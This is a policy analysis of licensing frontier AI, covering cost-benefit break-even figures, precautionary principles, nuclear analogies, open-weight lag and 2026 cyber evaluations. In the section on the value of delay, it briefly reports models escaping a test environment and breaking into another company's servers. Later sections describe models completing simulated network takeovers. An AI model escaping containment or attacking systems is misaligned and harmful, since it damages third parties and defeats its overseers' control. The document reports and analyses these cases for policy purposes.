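Suppose licensing costs $10 billion and halves the probability of a disaster that would cause $1 trillion in damage. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost only if p, the probability of the disaster without licensing, is above 10 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), or 2%. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Licensing pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
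| Cost falls to $1 billion | 0.2% |
| Cost rises to $100 billion | 20% |
| Licensing removes all the risk | 1% |
| Licensing removes 5% of the risk | 20% |
| Disaster costs $10 trillion | 0.2% |
| Disaster costs $100 billion | 20% |

A tenfold change in C, e or H moves the break-even probability tenfold, so the importance of each input depends on how far it could plausibly vary. Effectiveness cannot exceed 100%, and even a perfect licence only halves the required probability, from 2% to 1%. The size of the harm has almost no upper limit. Valuing each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, well below the figure that US agencies use, puts the cost of human extinction at $8 quadrillion. A $10 billion licensing scheme that halved the risk would then break even at a probability of one in 400,000.

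Prior permission is harder to justify when the possible harm is small. If a model could cause at most $20 billion of damage, the licence in the example would cost more than it saved, even if the disaster were certain.

Effectiveness, e, can also be negative, because a licence could make disaster more likely by pushing development towards less careful companies abroad. In that case no probability or size of harm could justify the licence, and a larger H would strengthen the case against it. Anyone who justifies licensing by the enormous harm of extinction therefore has to be fairly confident that licensing would reduce the risk at all.

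A licence that passes this test may still not be the best choice. Suppose p is 5% and H is $1 trillion, so the expected loss is $50 billion. A licence that halves this loss at a cost of $10 billion yields a net gain of $15 billion. If notification and emergency powers removed 40% of the loss for $1 billion, the net gain would be $19 billion. The fear of lawsuits also reduces risk without a licence, so p should be the probability that remains after that reduction.

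### Weak and strong precaution

Supporters of precaution often object that regulators cannot determine these numbers until it is too late. Precautionary principles are meant to guide decisions before the numbers are known, and they vary widely in strength.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives two well-known versions of the principle. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement, which scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, calls for precautionary measures even when some causes and effects are unproven, and does not require the measures to be cost-effective. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* quotes a stricter version, which says that when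 potential harms "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed".

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), accepts the weak versions as sensible, but they don't settle much about licensing. A legislator who accepts the Rio wording cannot reject licensing merely because the evidence is incomplete, but still has to judge whether it is cost-effective, which depends on p, e, H and C.

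Strong versions of the precautionary principle come much closer to requiring a licence. In *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, Applegate describes precaution as restricting an activity whose harms are uncertain but potentially serious until the uncertainty is largely resolved. Drug approval works this way. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the think tank AEI, points out that American drug makers must test a product and show that it is acceptably safe before they sell it. AEI considers this a poor model for general-purpose AI and would regulate particular uses instead.

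Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong principle is "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, has a model that might help terrorists make a virus and might also help doctors treat one. The strong principle forbids launching the model because nobody fully understands the danger, but it also forbids delaying the launch because nobody knows how many patients would die in the meantime.

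The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* replies that the risks on the two sides are often unequal. A country that saves energy instead of drilling for oil at sea avoids the risk of a disastrous spill without taking on any appreciable new risk. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks all risks cancel out, but delaying AI carries more risk than saving energy if the delayed model would have treated patients or found security flaws. Comparing the risks on each side is sensible, but regulators who do so are no longer following the strong precautionary principle.

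In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) later defended a narrower principle, which calls for special precautions against the worst cases when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected harm from catastrophic losses. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, which economists call uncertainty rather than risk.

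One response to uncertainty is to choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome, a rule called maximin. This rule may not settle whether to license AI development, because the worst outcome could be a catastrophe either way. An American company might cause one if no licence is required, and a less careful foreign company might cause one if it is. A legislator who expects licensing to help therefore has to argue that it makes catastrophe less likely, which requires at least a rough judgement of probability.

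### When waiting is worth the cost

Delay is especially valuable when a mistake would be permanent. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) borrows the idea of an option from finance. He argues that a regulator who knows too little about an irreversible harm should accept what society loses by waiting in order to keep the ability to prevent that harm later.

Suppose Larch wants to publish its model's weights. There is a 95% chance that publication is safe and brings $60 billion of benefits, and a 5% chance that it leads to $1 trillion of harm. The expected value of publishing now, in billions of dollars, is

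*0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 7*

Publishing now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But suppose a year of testing would reveal for certain whether the model was dangerous, at a cost of $6 billion in lost benefits if it was safe. The expected value of waiting is then

*0.95 × 54 = 51.3*

The gain from waiting comes entirely from what Larch learns. If the tests caught half of dangerous models and raised no false alarms, waiting would be worth $26.3 billion, still far more than publishing now. If they caught none, waiting would be worth only $1.3 billion, and Larch should publish now. The tests would need to catch only about 11% of dangerous models to justify waiting a year.

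The result changes if Larch keeps the weights and sells access through its own servers. Suppose it could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble, limiting the harm to $50 billion. Launching now would be worth 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 50, or $54.5 billion, which is more than waiting would be worth even if the test were perfect. Irreversibility is therefore a stronger reason to require permission for publishing weights than for selling access, unless customers could do something irreversible before Larch noticed.

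Waiting for permission can also do irreversible harm. Patients may die before the release of a model that could have helped them, and a rival that takes the lead during the delay may keep it. Any estimate of the value of waiting should subtract these losses, which grow with every month the authority takes to decide.

### Rights and compensation

Cost-benefit analysis leaves out whether the state has any right to restrain people who have harmed nobody. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick addressed this question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), starting from the view that people have rights that others may not violate, even to bring about a better overall result.

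Nozick asks why society should not let people violate each other's rights as long as they pay full compensation. One of his answers is that people would live in fear. If anyone could break your arm for a fixed price, you would be afraid even if nobody ever did, and nobody would owe you anything for that fear. So the state may prohibit some acts outright, even when the attacker could pay.

Risky acts are a harder case because almost everything people do carries some small chance of hurting someone, and banning all of it would stop people from driving or lighting a fire. Nozick doubts that a theory of natural rights can establish exactly how probable a harm must be before risking it violates someone's rights. He gives no threshold comparable to the 2% in the break-even example.

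Nozick offers a principle for compensating people restrained by a ban. Suppose the state forbids a man with epilepsy to drive because he might have a seizure at the wheel. He may never have hit anyone, and driving is an ordinary activity that many people depend on. Nozick argues that those who gain safety from the ban must compensate him for the disadvantage it causes, but not for everything he might have gained by driving. They owe nothing to someone forbidden to play Russian roulette with a neighbour's head, because that is neither an ordinary activity nor one that people depend on.

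Few people train frontier models, and nobody needs to do so to lead a normal life, so Larch would have a weak claim to compensation if an authority made it wait. A small clinic that relied on a downloaded model would have a stronger claim if the state suddenly made running the model illegal. Compensating the clinic would hardly change the break-even calculation, because it only transfers money from taxpayers to the clinic, but it would keep the state from making a few people pay for everyone's safety.

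Nozick's argument can also support restrictions. The Common Dreams writer complains that the public bears the risk of catastrophe "without ever having been asked". If a model killed most of humanity, the developer could not compensate the victims, so a promise of compensation would not justify letting the developer take the risk. This argument supports prohibition only if the risk is more than trivial, and opponents of licensing argue that nobody knows whether it is.

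### Do unreliable probabilities rule out a licence?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. Car insurers use records of past accidents, but AI has never caused anything like human extinction. Astronomers can combine observations of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the risk from large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guesswork.

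Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3%, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Even an expert with an excellent track record could greatly exaggerate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same estimates but never goes below 1%. With one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. The objection applies equally to company executives. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, but his position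 gives him no special method for calculating it.

Weil replies that any programme to reduce AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on an estimate of how large the risk is. So does a decision to do nothing. A legislator who agrees that a licence would cost $10 billion and halve the risk of a $1 trillion disaster, but rejects it as too expensive, is acting as if the probability of the disaster were below 2%. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if the forecasts are so unreliable, the two cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect restrictions on AI development to make catastrophe more likely, which means that e is negative in the break-even formula. They need evidence for this as much as their opponents need evidence for p.

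Weil's reply does not fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because their argument is partly about legitimacy. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof falls on those who want the restriction. Someone who accepts this can admit that inaction is a bet and still think the state needs more than a guess to justify forbidding something.

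This standard may be too strict for a danger without precedent, because it might take the catastrophe itself to convince everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this difficulty and favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A costly licence whose only purpose is to prevent extinction is unlikely to qualify.

Legislators do not always need an exact probability, because they only need to know whether it exceeds the break-even figure. Estimates from 0.25% to 12% all exceed a break-even figure of 0.2%, which favours the licence, but they fall on both sides of 2%, which would leave the question open. The probability and the break-even figure must refer to the same disaster. The tournament figures above concern extinction, so they cannot show how likely a $1 trillion cyberattack is.

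The objection is weaker against a licence aimed at more familiar harms. When Congress first required licences for plutonium in 1954, it had no statistics on terrorists with stolen bombs, but it knew how a nuclear weapon worked and what two of them had done to Japanese cities. Lawmakers could likewise base an AI licence on what tests and incidents show a model can do, such as breaking into hospital networks. They would still have to estimate how often criminals would use that ability and how much a licence would help, but they could learn from many past attacks on hospital networks, whereas human extinction has no past cases.

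## Is frontier AI enough like nuclear material for the same controls to work?

Sam Altman has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA. Klyman and Piliero (2024) discuss both ideas in *AI and the A-bomb* and conclude that AI and nuclear technology are more different than alike. The fact that both could cause a catastrophe doesn't show that the same controls would work for both. Nuclear controls depend on officials being able to find plutonium, weigh it and take it away, so similar controls would work for AI only if it has some component that officials can also find, measure and take away.

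### What would play the part of plutonium?

A frontier developer needs chips and know-how, and ends up with a file of weights. The table compares all three with plutonium.

| | Plutonium | Advanced chips | Model weights | Research findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce? | Yes | Yes, for now | Until someone publishes or steals them | Mostly not |
| Detectable from outside? | Often | Large clusters are | No | No |
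| Easy to copy? | No | No, but rivals can develop their own | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous in itself? | Yes | No | Depends on the model and the user | Rarely |
| Harmless uses | Few | Very many | Very many | Very many |
| Holders | Few | Many, but few have large clusters | A few companies, or anyone if open-weight | Anyone |
| Clear point where danger begins? | Roughly, the amount needed for a bomb | No | No | No |

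Chips resemble enrichment equipment more than plutonium. A warehouse full of chips is harmless, but training a frontier model requires a great many of them. In a similar case, the Atomic Energy Act requires a licence for a plutonium extraction plant before the plant has produced anything.

Weights are the closest match to plutonium itself, because whoever has them and the hardware to run them has the dangerous capability.

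Research findings correspond to the physics of the bomb. Much of that physics is in textbooks, but building a bomb also requires plutonium. AI research is largely public too. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, points out that anyone can read about the transformer (the design behind most language models) and the scaling laws that predict how capability grows with size. Building a model still requires chips, though better methods reduce the number needed. Controlling the research itself would be very intrusive. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists possible measures that include tracking the whereabouts of key researchers and monitoring their computers.

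### The case for controlling chips

Very few companies can make advanced chips, according to *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which criticizes the nuclear comparison. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production but depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Nvidia dominates chip design. Klyman and Piliero, who are also critics of the comparison, add that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. A regulator who knew where the chips were would have a good idea of who could train a frontier model.

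Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. They grade possible controls by technical readiness. "High" means there is no technological obstacle, "medium" means the control still needs significant work, and "low" means nobody has a working prototype.

| Control | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
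| Periodic inspections of data centres | High |
| Watching for new chip factories | High |
| Protecting weights from theft | Medium |
| Defining capability thresholds | Medium |
| Location tracking built into chips | Low |
| Limits on use built into chips | Low |
| Monitoring AI work through software | Low |

The grades are preliminary, and a "high" grade does not mean that governments would agree to the measure. If the grades are roughly right, officials could count chips and visit them today, but they would need new technology to control what the chips do from inside the hardware or software.

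AI Frontiers objects that smugglers have already moved large numbers of Nvidia chips to China despite American export controls. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) recounts a more recent claim by the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi K3 model, used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand.

These cases show that export controls can be evaded, but a nuclear-style licence would do more than an export control. Alder, the hypothetical nuclear laboratory, must report its stocks and transfers, and so must the companies it trades with. A similar rule for chips would track them after their first sale and require data centre owners to know who rents their facilities. This would make smuggling harder inside the country that adopted the rule, but it would not help with a data centre in Thailand unless Thailand had the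 same rule or the seller made tracking a condition of export.

Substitutes are a more serious long-term problem. A nuclear bomb requires fissile material, but a country denied advanced chips can learn to make better ones itself. Stout cites a study of American export restrictions on China from 2007. Imports of the restricted goods fell at first, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the restricted technologies. He thinks Chinese chips may still be a generation behind, but that the gap is narrowing and China has plenty of electricity to run larger numbers of weaker chips. Chip controls may therefore work for some years and then stop.

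Waiting also makes controls harder to introduce. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Inspectors who started late would have to find chips that companies had bought before anyone kept records.

### Could a developer hide a training run?

Koonin thinks the nuclear comparison fails mainly because AI development is harder to detect. Enrichment plants and reactors are large, and satellites and air samples can reveal them. Biological weapons are harder to find, but companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, and a government preparing an attack might reveal its plans by vaccinating its own population first. He considers AI the hardest of the three because there is nothing to detect. In his example, training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers looks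 exactly like weather forecasting from outside.

A model the size of Koonin's example is far from the frontier. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), 40 times as many, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). It is also hard to believe that AI companies could hide their largest sites, given how much electricity they need. Guerra and Khlaaf, in a report for the AI Now Institute, describe AI companies seeking 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt.

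Koonin's argument is stronger on what happens inside a facility. An inspector can swab an enrichment plant for traces of bomb-grade uranium. An inspector at a data centre could count the chips and measure the power, but would need access to the company's code and records to know whether it was training a new model or answering customers' questions. A licence could require a domestic company to give that access. Licensing would be much less useful against small models, or if developers learned to train dangerous models with far fewer chips.

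### Copying defeats the inventory

If a thief takes 250 g of plutonium from Alder, Alder's staff will find 250 g less than the books show. A thief who copies the weights of Larch, the hypothetical AI developer, leaves the originals in place, so an inventory check would find nothing missing. Larch can discover the theft only from other evidence, such as its network logs, and even then nobody can establish how many further copies exist. The FBI can recover stolen plutonium, but recovering one copy of the weights does not remove the others.

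The rules on pathogens are a better guide for frontier AI than the rules on nuclear material. They already cover something that people can copy, and they rely on registration, background checks and secure laboratories more than on measuring stocks. But growing a virus takes skill and equipment, whereas an AI model can be downloaded.

Security rules for weights could work in much the same way. The largest models can take hours to copy from outside the building, although Koonin writes that people can copy weight files in seconds. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes, which takes about six hours to send at one gigabit per second. If a developer limited all outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take about 26 days, giving security staff a reasonable chance of noticing. But an insider could carry the file out on a portable drive.

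A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without taking the file, by training its own model on the original's answers. This is called distillation. Stout reports that Anthropic caught three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Locked doors and background checks wouldn't prevent distillation, because it happens through the service the developer sells. Stout concludes that developers should police access to their models and that governments should not ban open weights. A licence could require developers to police access, though Stout does not propose one.

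### The same model can cure or kill

Nuclear suppliers can help a country generate electricity without helping it build a bomb. Klyman and Piliero describe American agreements under which nearly 50 countries receive reactor fuel and promise not to enrich uranium themselves. Klyman and Piliero see no peaceful purpose in enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. This goes slightly too far, since France extracts plutonium from used fuel to make new fuel, but inspectors do have particular processes to look for. AI has no such processes, since the same weights that help a chemist design a drug might help a terrorist design a nerve agent.

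AI is also harder to restrict because so many people benefit from it. Most countries gave up little by not building nuclear weapons. Koonin expects doctors, farmers and software developers to oppose limits on AI, and doubts that any government could sustain such limits for long. His argument is strongest against a general halt. Licensing a handful of frontier models would leave most AI unrestricted and need not stop even those models permanently. Licensing would still delay some benefits. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used an open-weight model from China to help defend itself against a hacking attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

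AI also differs from nuclear material in who owns it. When Congress first licensed nuclear material, the federal government owned all of it, whereas private companies already own the leading AI models. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from firms in 2023 and two from governments. An AI licence would therefore take control away from companies that already have it and have the money and motive to resist.

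### Where does the danger begin?

Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position in the world. AI Frontiers argues that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, because its strategic value grows gradually with its performance. If so, AI has no equivalent of the few kilograms of plutonium needed for a bomb, and a legislature has no natural threshold for requiring a licence.

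Nuclear regulators also deal with a danger that grows gradually. As Guerra and Khlaaf explain, radiation rules generally assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is completely safe. Regulators still set dose limits and require operators to keep exposure as low as they reasonably can. The law can therefore set a limit on a gradual danger, but someone has to decide how much risk the public should accept.

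AI has no generally accepted threshold for risk. Khlaaf and West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that nuclear risk analysis established thresholds that society accepts, while AI companies and safety organisations have been choosing their own. Nuclear engineers estimate how likely an accident is to damage the reactor core, release radiation and make people ill. Without comparable methods, an AI authority might approve models using standards the applicants had written. This would be a serious objection to copying nuclear licensing even if all chips and model weights were perfectly secure.

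Guerra and Khlaaf's history of nuclear regulation gives a partial answer. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but the first major study to quantify the risk of reactor accidents appeared in 1975. It left out some important causes, such as earthquakes and ageing equipment, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved away from it in 1979. The Three Mile Island accident that year was of a type the study had rated among the most probable, and it showed that regulators had paid too little attention to human error. The United States therefore licensed reactors for about two decades before it had accepted ways of calculating the risk. Supporters of an AI licence can cite this as a precedent for starting early, but licensing did not prevent the partial core meltdown at Three Mile Island.

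### How far behind are open-weight models?

A licence for releasing frontier models can delay a capability only until someone outside the licensing system publishes an equally good model. Several organisations have tried to measure how long that takes.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it found that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap in scores was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average at three months.

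The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute trusts the network result less because it rests on fewer tests. Open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

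Kimi K3 was well behind the best American systems in hacking tests by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026, it seemed to have closed most of the remaining gap, and Axios reported that it might rival those systems. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released the weights.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best models did so 20 times on average. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. The model's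 safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

*Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its research, includes a newer estimate from October 2026 that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking.

Open-weight models seem to trail closed models by roughly four to seven months, depending on the test. These figures compare release dates, so they leave out any time a closed model spent inside the company before launch. The gap could also grow again. UK AISI warns that its results do not show whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

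Models that are half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

### What a few months' delay is worth

Suppose Larch is ready to release its model in October, and an open-weight rival is six months behind. If the authority refuses Larch a licence, people can download a similar model in April, so the refusal keeps the capability from the public for only six months.

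This lowers *e*, the share of the risk that licensing removes, in the break-even rule. If the risk would otherwise be the same every month for five years, a six-month delay removes a tenth of it. A licence that costs $10 billion and is meant to prevent a $1 trillion disaster is then worth its cost only if the probability of the disaster is above 10%, compared with 2% for a licence that halves the risk.

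The delay helps more if people use it to prepare. UK AISI thinks the lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before criminals can download something similar. But a release licence can use up this time. If the authority takes four months to decide and nobody outside Larch can use the model in the meantime, defenders have two months left instead of six. An 18-month review, which is normal for some nuclear fuel plants, would end a year after the rival's weights appeared online. To preserve most of the defenders' lead, an AI authority would have to decide within weeks or let selected defenders use the model during the review.

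Rivals may not keep to their own schedule, however. A company that relies on distilling Larch's model cannot start until Larch offers access, so holding up Larch's release also holds up the rival. Let *s* be the share of Larch's delay that passes on to its rivals. Then

*defenders' head start = lag − (1 − s) × delay*

With a lag of six months and a delay of four, the head start is two months if rivals work independently (*s* = 0), four months if half the delay passes to them, and six if they depend entirely on Larch. The allegations about Kimi K3 suggest that *s* is above zero for some developers, but no published estimate gives its size.

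The lag matters much less for dangers that arise before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Preventing that would have been worthwhile even if every rival had published an equally capable model six months later. The lag also matters less for theft, which could give a criminal group or a foreign government the newest model immediately. These dangers are further reasons to license training, possession of weights or internal use as well as release.

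### What can a national licence do about foreign developers?

An American licence would bind Larch but not Moonshot or Z.ai, which develop their models in China. The United States could require companies to get permission before offering foreign models to American customers. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* opposes an outright ban, partly because no ban can recall weights already downloaded. But it describes a power that the Commerce Department could use to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models. The department has used this power against one company, the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky, and against a category of products, internet-connected cars with Chinese or Russian technology.

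A hosting rule would have some effect because the largest models do not fit on ordinary computers. Kimi K3 is 2.8 terabytes and needs a rack of expensive hardware, so most users would have to rent access from a company that a regulator could find. This protection probably would not last long, because Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

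Other American powers have larger gaps. Stout notes that putting Moonshot on the Entity List, the government's export blacklist, would restrict what American companies sell to it but would not stop an American from downloading its model. The main law on economic emergencies also exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

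A licence that applied only to domestic developers could also give foreign ones an advantage. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* says that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. Developers have built more than 200,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone. If the United States kept its companies from publishing weights, more developers worldwide would probably build on Chinese models, whose safeguards American regulators do not control.

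Koonin adds that a laboratory could respond to strict supervision by moving abroad or publishing its models. Banks put up with supervisors because they need a charter and access to the central bank, and he thinks AI companies have no such ties. But frontier developers depend on enormous data centres that are hard to move, and the United States controls exports of the chips inside them. Publishing the weights would also be an offence if the licence covered publication. Koonin's point applies better to a small laboratory that could rent its chips elsewhere.

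Koonin also calls regulation that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication". That would be a fair description of a licence that only slowed them down. A licence that also required good security might instead help them stay ahead, because a developer loses its lead fastest when a rival steals its model. Koonin too wants the government to invest in protecting model weights.

### Could an international agency check?

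An AI agency modelled closely on the IAEA would leave licensing to national governments. It would check that each government had declared its large data centres and kept to an agreed limit. Some proposals are stricter. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan described by Barnett and colleagues, combines a treaty with licences that depend on training compute. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for 20 years.

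Inspectors could check some of this with existing methods, by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and comparing the total with manufacturers' sales records. A monthly count, in line with the IAEA's target for plutonium, could reveal a missing cluster before the end of a five-month training run like Larch's. Chip factories are even easier to monitor, because there are only dozens of the most advanced ones. For this reason, Barnett and colleagues think rival countries could easily verify a halt to the production of new AI chips. But a halt would deny chips to everyone, including developers that could meet a licence's conditions.

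Hidden chips would be the main weakness. A government could keep a data centre off its list, as Iraq did with its enrichment programme, by using chips it bought before tracking began. Inspectors would also struggle to verify that nobody had copied a set of weights. Another article on AI Frontiers proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major American and Chinese AI companies, so that a slowdown would not have to wait for new technology. This could work well for known companies, but auditors inside them might learn nothing about a secret military project.

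Governments would also have to want the agreement. Koonin compares it with climate treaties, which countries tend to sign and then break once complying becomes expensive. He expects the temptation to cheat to be greater with AI because it brings military advantages. He also expects democracies to comply visibly while nobody can tell whether authoritarian states do. However, an AI agreement could start with only two countries, since the United States and China have most of the computing power. Klyman and Piliero recall that the United States shared locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union because each side was safer if the other's weapons were secure. Two governments that both feared losing control of AI might cooperate for the same reason, though they would accept shared locks much more readily than limits on their own strength.

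Koonin prefers narrow agreements, such as agreements against AI systems that design biological weapons or help attack the computers that control nuclear weapons. His model is the screening of DNA orders, which works because a dangerous sequence eventually has to become a physical product. But a ban on the AI system itself would face the same detection problem that he raises against broader treaties.

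Klyman and Piliero borrow from two other agreements. One, on naval incidents, requires the American and Russian navies to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres, and a similar agreement could require notice of large training runs. The other, the Outer Space Treaty, makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. If governments were likewise responsible for their AI companies, they would have a strong reason to license those companies, and could do so without waiting for an international inspectorate.

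### Which nuclear controls carry over

Nuclear rules on production equipment carry over best to frontier AI. As long as frontier training needs large clusters of chips from a few manufacturers, a state can require permission to assemble or use such a cluster, and can find most of those who do so without permission. Regulators would decide who may train a model and under what security, because they can't inspect the model before it exists.

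The security rules also carry over if lawmakers treat model weights more like a virus than like plutonium. They can require guards, background checks and limits on outgoing data, but they cannot rely on an inventory to reveal a theft. The nuclear rules help much less in deciding how capable a model must be before it needs a licence, or how safe it must be. Congress left the nuclear safety standard largely to the regulator, which had decades to develop it while the technology changed slowly.

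The ban on unlicensed possession of nuclear material carries over only partly to AI models. Someone caught with a stolen copy of Larch's unreleased model is much like someone caught with plutonium, since there is no innocent way to have obtained either. But Kimi K3's maker offered it for anyone to download. Criminalizing possession of it would turn many ordinary programmers into offenders, and the police would have no practical way to find most of the copies.

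## What do the tests and incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about the need for control in advance?

No test can provide the probability of disaster that the break-even rule requires, but tests can measure what the newest models are capable of, and incidents show at what stage things go wrong. Both matter for deciding whether a licence should cover training, internal use or release.

### Attacks on computer networks

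The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the simulated network attack in which Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps. A model starts with access to a small company's network and tries to take over all of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

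A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, the rise could be luck, since if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least that far ahead nearly one time in five. A second simulated network gives better evidence of improvement, because the April version never completed it and the newer one did so three times in ten. Both versions had the same model name, so an authority that had approved the first would have had to decide whether its approval covered the second.

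AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system, because the simulated networks have no active defenders and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. In *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, Quinn took the April results to mean that the threat Anthropic had described was still unconfirmed. But many real networks are badly defended, and AISI expects the model would do even better if it could work longer on each attempt.

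AISI also estimates how quickly these abilities are growing. It tracks the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since beaten that trend. The estimate is rough, because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. If the estimate is about right, the length would grow roughly 14-fold during an 18-month review like those for some nuclear fuel plants.

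OpenAI made a stronger claim about its GPT-6 Astra model. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules on dangerous capabilities, a model's hacking ability is "Critical" if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model.

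Astra scored 100% on an existing test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and found two unreported flaws in the process. In expert-led trials, it also produced working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. Whether it could do the same to "many" critical systems is partly a matter of judgement, and OpenAI both wrote the definition and made that judgement.

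A developer may benefit from advertising how powerful its model is, but the Critical label also had drawbacks for OpenAI. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the extra safeguards may interrupt legitimate work.

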